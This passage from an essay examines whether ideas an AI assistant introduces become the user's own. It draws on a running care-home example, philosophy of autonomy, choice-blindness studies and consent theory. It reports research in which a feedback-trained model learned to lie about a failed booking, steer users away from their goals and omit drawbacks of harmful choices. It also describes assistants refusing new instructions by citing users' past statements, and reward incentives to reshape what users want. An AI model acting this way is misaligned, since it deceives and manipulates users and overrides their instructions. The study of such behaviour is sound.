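As the conversations went on, more of the users' own requirements followed from something the assistant had done. The researchers sorted 30 user-created requirements by hand. In 18 of them, the user was responding to a draft, a plan or other material from the assistant. The assistant had invited the user to choose the next step in only three. This is fairly reassuring, because reacting to a draft is a good way to find out what one wants. But the draft also determines what the user reacts to. Someone who reads a plan for moving her mother to a care home will probably ask for changes to that plan, not for a plan that keeps her mother at home.

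The exact percentages depend on which model does the judging. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37 percent of requirements to the assistant's messages, whereas the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B traced 77 percent. The small model was probably less reliable, because Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed far more closely with GPT-5.2 on which actions led to which requirements. One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and found more than 90 percent of it correct. Some of the errors credited users with requirements that the assistant had worked out from a broad goal, which would understate the assistant's share.

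CoTrace also counts only stated requirements. Kim and colleagues found that autonomous agents, which can act without discussing each step, created only 5 to 18 percent of requirements in real logs. In simulations, forcing an agent to send a message before each action raised the agent's share from 24.5 to 42.9 percent. The increase may be partly because agents that discuss their plans have more chances to propose things. But an agent that chooses the cheaper care home without saying so has still made a decision for the user, and CoTrace would miss it.

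### Vague requests and hidden decisions

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when users are vague. They had language models play both user and assistant in writing, planning and data-analysis tasks. The assistant ordinarily contributed about 31 percent of the requirements, but its share rose to 70 percent when the simulated user gave only loose hints, and to 51 percent when the user asked leading questions such as "could you look into those topics?" In one session, the user only mentioned two mathematical problems that might be relevant to a paper, and the assistant decided, among other things, that the section should be one flowing narrative without subheadings.

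The 70 percent figure may not apply to real users, who may be vague in different ways from a model instructed to be vague. Still, the assistant has to settle any details the user leaves open, so a vague request is decent evidence of the user's broad aim but poor evidence that they wanted the specific details in the result. The extra requirements didn't clearly improve the work either, since the number created in a session had almost no correlation with the quality of the result.

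In one study, ten people worked in pairs to plan two trips, one with a language model and one with a human partner. They rated their own contribution and the model's on a five-point scale, then rated both again after seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. Nine of the ten said the analysis helped them notice something new. One was surprised by how much the model had decided without being told to, and another agreed with the final plan but said "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

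The largest change was in how much of the *carrying out* people credited to themselves, which fell by an average of 1.8 points. Their ratings of their own goal shaping rose by 0.2 points, and their ratings of the model's goal shaping fell by 0.4. Individual ratings of the model's goal shaping moved by an average of 1.6 points, but some rose and others fell. So the study suggests that people are unsure how much an assistant shaped their goals, but not that they generally underestimate it.

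The study had only ten participants, all of whom used AI often and were planning something familiar. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have adjusted their ratings toward the numbers on the screen. One participant complained that the tool gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the assistant's options. Ana could make the same complaint, since she spent a month comparing costs and thinking about her mother, and much of that thinking never appeared in the chat.

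People could disagree about how to interpret even a perfect record of who introduced each requirement. In one study, two graduate students acting as teaching assistants were shown how much two other students had relied on AI for an assignment. They saw broadly similar patterns of use, but for one student's work, one assistant gave a score of 0 and the other kept the original score of 100.

### When a system can gain by changing what people want

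The influence described so far could be entirely accidental. But training can also give a system an incentive to influence people, even if nobody intends it, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains.

Researchers usually model an AI system's choices as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward, and the action affects which state comes next. The rule that assigns rewards stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it change. They add a variable $\theta$ for the user's cognitive state, which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she evaluates things. The next situation and the next cognitive state both depend on what the system does:

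$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The reward is now $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, so the same event can produce a different reward if the user has changed. If her wants can change, the system can increase its reward either by satisfying them or by changing them into wants that are easier to satisfy.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later one at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories gives the same total after two steps and a higher one from the third step on. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings will therefore convert him. They also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a user can change once and can't change back. If the changed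 user would give sufficiently higher ratings on average, then over a long enough period the system does best by changing her, however low the initial ratings are.

Ana's wants also became easier to satisfy. In early March she wanted her mother to be safe at home, which no assistant could guarantee, but by the end of the month she wanted an email, which her assistant could write in seconds. There is no sign that training taught her assistant to steer her toward the email, but training a system to satisfy users could reward such a change.

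Training the system to consider only the immediate result rules out influence that takes time to work, but not influence that works at once. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system with a short horizon may use it when one with a longer horizon would not. Sharma and colleagues raise a related concern that training on preference data may not reliably make assistants less disempowering if the data record only momentary satisfaction.

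### Whose wants should count

The other approach is to choose more carefully whose evaluation the system should maximize. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options and find a serious problem with each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to change her, as with Bob |
| The user's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves afterward |
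| The user's at the start | She can get stuck with old wants, or suffer when she gets what she once wanted |
| The user's as she would have become without the system | The system can't help her improve on that, and may still influence her badly |
| The user's at each moment, as long as the system doesn't change how her wants develop | The system may be able to do very little |
| The user's at the present step only | The system is less capable, and influence that works at once remains |
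| One that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the user |
| All the evaluations she might come to hold, with no action that any of them ranks below doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

An assistant can influence what a user later wants, so relying on later wants is risky even though people often know better in hindsight. Suppose Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice could then end up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start. By the same standard, Ana's happiness with the care home in April would settle the matter, however she came to want it.

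Relying on what the user wanted earlier causes a different problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, an assistant that followed what Ana wanted in early March would keep looking for carers even if she had visited the home, talked to her mother and changed her mind for good reasons.

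*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) shows that something like this already happens. It collects public reports of assistants citing a user's earlier statements to resist a new instruction. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant listed the user's previous "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused. In an experiment with 360 people, some received a letter suspending an arrangement although the instruction was to cancel it. Three-quarters of them sent the letter, including 11 people who still said at the end that they wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent followed the instruction. Open resistance seems less dangerous because people can see that there is something to dispute.

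The remaining option is to go by what Ana would have wanted without the assistant. This seems the fairest option in her case, but nobody can observe those wants. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person's wants would have developed if the system had done nothing, and they admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define. Without the assistant, Ana might have talked to her brother more, or her mother's doctor might have suggested a home in May. It is also unclear why the wants she would have had should count as better than her current ones. If the assistant had taught her something true about the risks of falls, it would be unreasonable to ignore what she learned.

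The table's last option avoids choosing among Ana's wants by requiring all of them to agree. Kanwal and Tran object that it would probably recommend doing nothing in most real situations, and Carroll and colleagues concede that it is very conservative. Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show how each option can fail but not how often it would. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants change without first settling on a theory of which wants count.

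### Learning to steer users

A language model trained on user approval can learn to try to change what the user wants. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on approval from simulated users. In one scenario, a user wanted to book a trip but the booking tool failed, and admitting the failure tended to earn a bad rating. The model often learned to lie about the booking, but it sometimes tried to talk the user out of the trip, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

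In another scenario, simulated users were undecided about whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. In a separate scenario, they found that even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior, it could learn to do so with those users alone.

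The experiments show that the incentive Carroll and colleagues describe can affect what a model learns, but not that commercial assistants have learned the same thing. The users were language models, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. They also found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem, so a provider couldn't rule it out from good scores.

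*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), one of several later works on the problem, uses the term *preference laundering* for prolonged interaction that turns a system's own objectives into the user's preferences. If the provider earned a fee whenever a user chose a care home, a month of gentle suggestions could lead Ana to sincerely request one, and the assistant would then seem to be only doing what she asked.

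*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI systems should follow some changes in people's moral preferences and may need to ignore others, and that telling them apart requires understanding what caused each change. A later decision may reflect more thought, or the person may not have settled views yet. The cause is the right thing to look for in Ana's case, though her transcripts may contain little evidence of it.

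Kanwal and Tran don't try to choose one set of wants. They accept that assistants will influence people and propose limits on how. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and values. A system would try to improve the user's well-being without creating too much conflict among these layers, and without leading her somewhere she would reject later. If $D_t$ measures how much the layers disagree at step $t$ of an interaction that ends at step $T$, the first of these limits is

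$$D_0 + \gamma D_1 + \gamma^2 D_2 + \dots + \gamma^T D_T \le \varepsilon$$

where $\gamma$ can give later conflict less weight, and $\varepsilon$ is the most conflict the designers will allow. The limit could be useful if Ana's exhaustion favored the home while her commitment to her mother favored carers. It would do nothing if the conversations had brought all the layers into line behind the home.

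The second limit depends on whether Ana would approve given the preferences she ends up with, so it has the same weakness as counting only her later wants. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want limits on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's preferences. This seems more promising than searching for a single correct set of wants, but someone still has to decide how much change is too much. The system also has to infer Ana's preferences from her behavior, feedback and language, including the requests whose meaning is in doubt.

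### Acting before anyone asks

Some assistants don't wait for a request. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) defines proactive systems as those that anticipate users' needs, take the initiative and act without explicit instructions. *Claude Duet is Anthropic's proactive AI agent* (Schoon, 2026) presents Claude Duet as a rival to Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Muse was still at the top of the App Store six weeks after its launch, and that most people "still have absolutely no idea what to do with" such assistants. People who don't know what to ask for may be especially likely to accept whatever the assistant proposes.

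*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) argues that AI assistants can *intercept* a user's initiative. People often work out what they want by taking small steps, such as checking a calendar, comparing two restaurants or rereading an email. An assistant that predicts the result can skip those steps, and the user may never form the want those steps would have led to. The paper describes two ways this could go wrong. The assistant might keep serving the user's existing preferences, making it harder for her to notice that she wants something different. Or it might exploit the fact that her preferences can change in order to keep her engaged.

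Human assistants also anticipate people's wishes, and few employers complain. Schiller and colleagues reply that a human assistant has her own standpoint, whereas an AI assistant responds from within the user's perspective. This difference matters less than they suggest if the software serves its provider's interests, because it then brings in another perspective that the user can't easily see. Their argument is philosophical and partly about future systems, so we can learn from it what might happen but not how often it does. Skipping a few steps is surely harmless when a user only wants to know when to leave for a meeting, but it is riskier when she would have made up her mind by going through those steps.

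Many proactive systems ask permission. In the assistant built for the *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), one part watches what the user does and proposes a goal. If the user accepts, another part carries it out and reports back only when it has finished or found the task impossible. If Ana's assistant noticed her searches about falls and offered to contact three care homes, her request would consist only of the word "yes".

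That yes is some evidence of what she wants, but it always follows a suggestion, as in the second half of the Bayesian example. The provider would never learn how many users would have asked unprompted, so it couldn't estimate how much difference the suggestion had made. If the assistant contacted the homes without asking, the provider would have even less evidence. Ana might leave the appointments in place because she wanted them, because she was too tired to cancel them or because she hadn't noticed them.

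Users can also say in advance what kind of initiative they want an assistant to take. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Google DeepMind gave 16 people a writing tool for a week and let them create AI partners, choosing each one's role and when it should step in. Setting up the partners became a way to plan their work. Suggestions were helpful when they fitted the context, respected the writer's current goal and left the writer in control. Ana could similarly tell her assistant to look for carers but not to bring up moving her mother unless she does. If she gave that instruction before the first suggestion, it would be better evidence of what she wants than a yes to a particular proposal.

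## Whether approval makes an assistant's idea the user's own

Ana could reply that even if the idea of the care home began with the assistant, it is hers now, because she has thought about it for a month and stands by it. Many philosophers would agree with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes *autonomy* as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that a person takes as her own and that don't come from manipulation. In some of the most influential theories, whether a desire is her own depends on whether she endorses it.

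The endorsement these philosophers have in mind is the user's approval of the *desire* that led her to ask for the email, which no button in the app records. Her thumbs-up was for the email's wording, and she could have liked the wording while doubting the plan.

### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, begins with the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't. Frankfurt calls the craving a first-order desire and the wish a second-order desire. Some second-order desires have little to do with action, as in his example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving without wanting to take the drug. Frankfurt is more interested in *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

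Frankfurt compares three addicts who crave a drug and can't resist it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and, when he gives in, feels moved by a force that isn't his own. The wanton addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would revive it if it faded. Although he couldn't have resisted, Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants the craving to move him and has thereby made it his own.

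Ana wants her mother to move into a care home, though part of her would still like to keep her mother where she is. By the end of March, she wants to act on the first desire. By Frankfurt's standard, that makes the desire her own, and the assistant's reply she read in March doesn't change this. She would resemble his unwilling addict if she suspected that tiredness was driving her and hated being moved by it, but she doesn't feel that way. She didn't even need to think about it for a month, since Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously.

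In a footnote, Frankfurt supposes that someone deliberately made the willing addict an addict, and he suggests that both people may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who flip separate switches for the same light at the same moment. If he is right, Ana can fully own her decision, and a provider that deliberately steered her toward it could also be fully responsible for it.

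Watson objects in *Free Agency* that a second-order volition is only another desire, and a person could be as indifferent to it as the wanton addict is to his craving. If Ana needs a second-order desire to make a first-order desire her own, she seems to need a third-order desire to make the second-order one her own, and so on forever. Frankfurt had expected this worry and answered that when someone identifies with a desire decisively, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary, because being decisive may just mean refusing to ask. He adds that if commitment is what makes a desire one's own, the orders of desire may be unnecessary, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action.

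Frankfurt later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". Ana is satisfied in this sense, so she doesn't need third- or fourth-order desires. But she would be just as satisfied if a skilled hypnotist had given her the desire. Cyr describes a popular objection to theories like Frankfurt's, which look only at how a person's mind is structured when she acts. The objection is that brainwashing could produce the same structure.

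Watson instead asks what a person values, meaning the aims and principles she would defend as part of a good life when she is calm and not deceiving herself. This describes Ana better than Frankfurt's theory does. She judged that a care home was the best option and then came to want it, rather than starting with the desire and deciding whether she wanted to have it. Watson also observes that people can want things out of habit without valuing them, like someone who still recoils from divorce but sees no reason to stay married. Ana could apply his test by asking herself about the home after a good night's sleep. If she still thought it best, she could rule out exhaustion as the whole explanation, but not a month of slanted answers, which could have changed what she values as well as what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's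 reflective judgments as much as her everyday decisions.

### How the approval came about

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two responses to the regress. Frankfurt and some others look for the right structure among a person's desires, while Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele look at how she came to have or endorse them.

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, agrees that an autonomous person identifies with the influences that motivate her, but adds a requirement about how she comes to identify with them, which he calls *procedural independence*. Nothing may influence this process in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). This rules out endorsement produced by manipulation or any other influence that bypasses reflection.

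In one version of Ana's month, the assistant gives her accurate prices for carers and homes. In another, the provider has told it to leave out the cheaper carers. Ana ends up with the same desire in both and is equally content with it, so Frankfurt has no reason to treat the two cases differently. Dworkin can say that she endorsed the desire independently only in the first. This improves on Frankfurt's view, but Ana can't tell which case she is in by examining her own mind, because the difference lies in the provider's instructions.

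Procedural independence doesn't require Ana to form her desires without other people. Some philosophers require a stronger condition, *substantive independence*, which rules out constraint by others in forming one's plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this condition would deny autonomy to people who freely choose a life under someone else's authority, such as a soldier or a nun, and so would favor some ways of living over others.

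The weakness of Dworkin's condition is that the word "alien" is vague. Hypnosis is alien and a good argument isn't, but a helpful assistant that mentions an option once and then discusses it every evening falls somewhere in between. Vice also argues that endorsement and procedural independence together aren't enough for autonomy.

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, lets a person decide which influences are alien to her, depending on whether she would reject the resulting desire if she knew how it had developed. He imagines a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, a memory she has suppressed. If learning the truth would make her disown the cause, her autonomy is in doubt. But someone who thinks her parents were too strict may still accept the character they gave her, which is enough to pass the test. She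 can disapprove of a desire's cause, and be unenthusiastic about the desire itself, as long as she isn't deeply alienated from it, which would involve wanting to repudiate it and resist its effects.

Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, considers the attention to history a crucial advance over Frankfurt. Christman has changed how he uses it, however. In his 1991 version, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets three conditions:

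- She didn't resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Her lack of resistance didn't come from something that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The two versions could lead to different conclusions about Ana. Suppose that in mid-March she had seen a graph of her opinion rising each evening after she closed the app. She might have felt that the assistant was wearing her down and taken a week off, in which case she would fail the 1991 test. In April, her brother shows her the original reply. She would probably say that it was a good suggestion, and so pass the later test. If he also discovered that the provider earned a commission from care homes, she might disown the idea, or she might be furious with the provider and still want the home.

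Christman's account seems to treat forgetting the right way. On that account, Ana doesn't lose ownership of a desire merely because she can't say where it came from, because ownership depends on how she would react if she learned its origin. Her brother can find out some of that by telling her.

Her reaction may not be reliable, though. Christman himself reviews evidence that people resist information that threatens their self-image and look for flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. By April, Ana is proud of having made a hard decision alone, and she has told her family about it. She also has practical reasons not to reopen the question. People who learned that their autocomplete tool was biased also kept their new opinions, and it is unclear how many had good reasons. So if Ana doesn't reject the idea in April, that is weaker evidence of autonomy than it would have been in March.

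Reflection can also do damage. Christman describes someone who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Her partner may be shocked even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever. Repeatedly questioning one's own commitments can shake them in the same way. If an assistant asked Ana every evening whether she really wanted the home, she might become less sure even of things she had good reason to be sure of.

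Christman still wants to treat people as the authorities on their own commitments, at least in politics, his main subject. He separates *epistemic* authority, which a person has because she knows the facts about herself, from *normative* authority, which she has because the commitment is hers to make. Ana could have normative authority without much epistemic authority. Her brother should take her word that she now favors the home, but he needn't accept her account of how she came to favor it.

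Mele has explored the historical question through stories about manipulation. The best known, in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), is about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she has developed over the years. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things, and their dean wants her to work harder. He hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values like Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, fully approves of her new values.

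Beth's mind now works like Ann's, so Frankfurt's account gives no reason to call only one of them autonomous. Dworkin could point to the brainwashing as the difference. Christman's test is harder to apply. If Beth learned what had happened, she would judge it by her new values and might conclude that the dean had done her a favor. Christman requires that this reflection be undistorted, but Beth can reason as clearly as Ann, and her reflection seems faulty only because of where her values came from. Mele answers that a person's values aren't autonomously her own if somebody instilled them by bypassing her ability to control her mental life and she can't get rid of them.

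Ana is much closer to Ann than to Beth. She could see the suggestion on her screen, she disliked it, and it became more appealing as she compared costs and risks herself. She could also give it up if she visited the home and hated it. *Autonomy and History* (2014) reports that most philosophers who require a desire to have the right history mean that it must have the right origin, though Mikhail Valdman has proposed an alternative. Ana's desire began with one sentence, and nearly everything after that involved her own thinking. That thinking is the best reason to say that the idea has become hers, although Stark's experiments suggest that it also made her more likely to misremember coming up with the idea herself.

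### Reflecting with the same assistant

That reason is weaker if Ana did the thinking with the assistant. She asks it whether she is being selfish, and it replies kindly that looking after herself isn't selfish and that many families find a move improves everyone's relationships. She feels relieved and from then on fully endorses her desire. The reply may be true, but she was using the assistant to test an idea that came from it, so the test could miss the assistant's mistakes.

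Christman tries to prevent this kind of circle by excluding reflection under influences that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, torture, and an education that severely limits the opportunity to raise questions. An assistant doesn't guarantee a result, since Ana can disagree with it, and on another evening it might make the case for carers. His condition therefore seems to allow the assistant's influence, even though its answers could make one result much more likely. A stricter condition would need a limit on how much influence is acceptable, and it might rule out a close friend's influence as well.

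If the assistant is literally part of Ana's mind, her position looks more ordinary. People always test their thoughts with the brain that produced them, and we don't usually think this makes their reflection worthless. But they also get some protection from other people, such as a doctor or a sister, who can disagree with them. Ana keeps that protection as long as she also discusses the home with people who haven't discussed it with the same assistant.

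Cheng and Song (2026) describe what can happen without it in *When the Loop Closes*. One of them had written elaborate instructions for a language model to help regulate his thinking, and had given the model an account of his values and attachments. Within 48 hours he was handing decisions to the model and using its text to answer other people's criticism. He could still describe his state accurately, but he used his capacity for reflection to defend the arrangement, a pattern Cheng and Song call *metacognitive co-option*. Two people noticed a change in him before he told them about the system. He recovered after someone interrupted him and he took medication to sleep.

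This is a single, self-reported case, and one of the two observers became the subject's coauthor. The subject also has bipolar disorder, and Cheng and Song acknowledge that they can't rule out a hypomanic episode (a milder form of mania) as part of the explanation. Still, the case shows how someone can reflect a great deal without getting any distance from what he is reflecting on.

### Defending choices they never made

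Ana can also give excellent reasons for choosing the home, but that doesn't prove the choice was hers. Research on *choice blindness* shows that people can give reasons for choices they never made. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* describes an experiment at Lund University in Sweden in which people picked the face they found most attractive and then received a different one. Most didn't notice the switch and went on to explain why they had picked the face they received.

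Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) reported the original version in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand over the one the participant had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Some justified their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings.

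Most people care little about how attractive a stranger is, so the Lund group next studied political opinions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked 162 Swedish voters, before a general election, about issues that divided the left from the right. They secretly altered some answers so that each voter's overall score favored the opposite side, then asked the voters to explain their answers. Voters detected at most 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent of voters accepted the false score. Nearly half were then willing to consider switching sides.

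In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes last. Their 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. A week later, their opinions were still closer to the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them. The team found the same pattern again with 232 people. Psychologists elsewhere have also found choice blindness in eyewitnesses. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) showed that some accept a face they didn't pick from a lineup as their own choice.

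The finding about the effect of arguing is the most relevant to Ana, because she has spent a month making arguments. No matter how she got the idea, she could sincerely defend the home to her brother and become more attached to it by doing so.

These experiments don't show that people lack real preferences or that their reasons are worthless. Participants caught many of the switches, especially in the 2018 experiments, and it is sensible to assume that a researcher has handed back the photograph you pointed to. If Ana says that her mother fell twice and that carers can't be there at night, those are good reasons for her decision whoever thought of them, but they don't show where the decision came from. Nobody falsified Ana's choice after she made it, so the experiments are evidence about her explanation of the choice, not about the choice itself.

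Doris (2018) concludes from psychology that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behavior. Philosophers have typically held that morally responsible action requires accurate self-awareness. If they are right, hardly anyone acts responsibly. Christman's test avoids this conclusion because it doesn't require Ana to already know her history.

### Approval in real conversations with Claude

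Sharma and colleagues defined a similar idea of autonomy so that they could measure it. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate or her judgments and actions don't fit her own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that doesn't express her position.

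Values in this sense are deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences. Ana can therefore also judge the idea by asking whether moving her mother into the home fits what she has long cared about, without working out who suggested it. If she has always believed that families should look after their own parents, the move may conflict with her values even though she approves of it now, but it may fit them well if she has always put safety first.

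Researchers can rarely settle such matters from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude models screened and rated the 1.5 million conversations, all from one week in December 2025. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about healthcare and wellness, and under 1 percent of those about software development. Ana's evenings involved both family and health, and she was tired and worried, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a risk factor.

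In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments, nearly all users asked the assistant to judge for them, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they seldom pushed back. Ana's question about being selfish also asked for a judgment, though a single question would probably count as mild.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users appeared to adopt distorted beliefs and act on them in about 0.048 percent of conversations, and to take actions that didn't fit their values in about 0.018 percent. In roughly 50 cases, users regretted sending AI-drafted messages, often to partners or relatives. Their remarks included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound because they looked at conversations one at a time and many people who regret something never return to tell the assistant.

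Conversations in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs got more thumbs-up than average, as did those with only the potential for harm. Users who had acted against their values gave far fewer, partly because the raters often identified these cases by the users' expressions of regret. Still, it makes sense that people complain when they notice a conflict with their values but not when they have come to believe something false. A provider that relies on thumbs-up would therefore miss users who are content with their false beliefs.

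Training on general preferences may not prevent disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts likely to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best. The share of disempowering replies changed little when the model chose from more candidates, so selecting with the model offered little protection.

High approval may also come from people who want to defer, and Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as disempowering in itself. A user might have decided long ago that she makes bad decisions about money and would rather follow good advice. Frankfurt would say that she wants the advice to move her, and on a purely procedural view she can choose this autonomously. Her thumbs-up would then express a settled wish to defer, but it wouldn't show that she shares the particular judgment she deferred to. A single rating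 also can't distinguish her from someone too tired to argue.

### Friends, books and other ordinary influences

Suppose a colleague, rather than an assistant, had mentioned a care home to Ana over lunch in March, and she had disliked the idea, thought about it for a month, forgotten the lunch and decided a home was best. We would still call the decision hers. People have always picked up ideas from friends, parents and novels, forgotten where they came from and lived by them, and it is hard to see why ideas from a program should be different.

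This is a strong objection, and philosophers of autonomy take it seriously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that a plausible account of basic autonomy must count most adults as autonomous, since we connect autonomy with responsibility, equal political standing and protection from paternalism. A theory that required people to remember the sources of their ideas would fail this test. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called autonomy free of all external influence a "philosophical fantasy". He also describes feminist and communitarian critics who argued that relationships and communities help form people's capacity to understand themselves as well as constrain it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses such views under the name *relational autonomy*.

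The objection seems right about Ana's case as described. If the colleague's suggestion could become hers through a month of honest thought, so could the assistant's. Anyone who disagrees has to point to a difference between assistants and friends or books.

One possible difference between an assistant and a colleague is scale, but scale is mainly a reason to worry about society. An idea doesn't become less Ana's because other people have it, and religious texts and national broadcasters have reached huge audiences too. According to a figure that Sharma and colleagues cite, ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in late 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI assistance makes people's writing and ideas more alike. If thousands of people in Ana's position receive the same suggestion, a small bias in it could send many more people into care homes across a country, whereas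 the biases of thousands of colleagues would partly cancel out. Scale affects Ana herself when she looks for a second opinion. Her brother may agree with her because he asked the same assistant, and she would then count one source twice.

Assistants also adapt to the individual, which books can't do. A suggestion that fits Ana's worries and vocabulary will be easier for her to mistake for her own thought. But friends adapt too, and they usually know her better. If a good friend mentioned the home gently because he knows she feels guilty, we would call that tact. Whether adaptation threatens her autonomy depends on what the assistant adapts *to*. An assistant trained to say whatever wins approval may give her the reassurance that stops her thinking, while one that keeps track of her long-standing values might remind her of a promise she once made to her mother. Sharma and colleagues suggest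 that personalized models that track a user's values in this way could make distortion less likely.

The most convincing difference between an assistant's suggestion and a colleague's is the provider's interest in the user's choice. A colleague at lunch rarely gains anything from Ana's choice, and if he owned a care home she would probably know. Salespeople and advertisers do have something to gain, but people recognize them and discount what they say. An assistant can speak in a friend's tone on behalf of a company whose interests the user never sees. This matters under Christman's test because learning of a hidden commission could make Ana reject a desire she would otherwise keep. This doesn't make every suggestion from a commercial assistant suspect. If the provider gained nothing from the care home, Ana would have no such fact to discover, and the assistant's suggestion would be much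 like the colleague's.

Sharma and colleagues compare the assistant's position with a doctor's. Doctors control access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their own health, so they could easily disempower them. Medical institutions responded by training doctors in ethics and making the patient's autonomy and best interests central principles. A patient who takes her doctor's advice, and later forgets that it was advice, has usually still made up her own mind. She can trust her decision partly because other people have tried to make sure the doctor was acting in her interest.

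## Whether informed consent survives when the source is forgotten

However much Ana approves of the care home, the staff need her signature before they may move her mother in, look after her and send the bills. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the main function of informed consent in medical ethics is to permit substantial interventions in someone's body or private life, which would normally be wrong without it. Most of the theory comes from medicine, where people usually consent for themselves and not, like Ana, for a parent.

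### Consent as autonomous authorization

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, which they call *effective* consent, a person consents if she and the institution have followed the rules, such as having a witness or waiting a day. In the second, which they call *autonomous authorization*, she intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and without others substantially controlling her.

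Consent can be autonomous without being effective, and the reverse. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her twin sister. She has expected to face this choice for years and has discussed it with the transplant team, so her consent is autonomous. It isn't effective, because the legal age for agreeing to surgery in her state is twenty-one. Ana's consent could be effective without being autonomous. If her paperwork is in order, the home has her effective consent, because no care home's rules require a relative to say where she got the idea.

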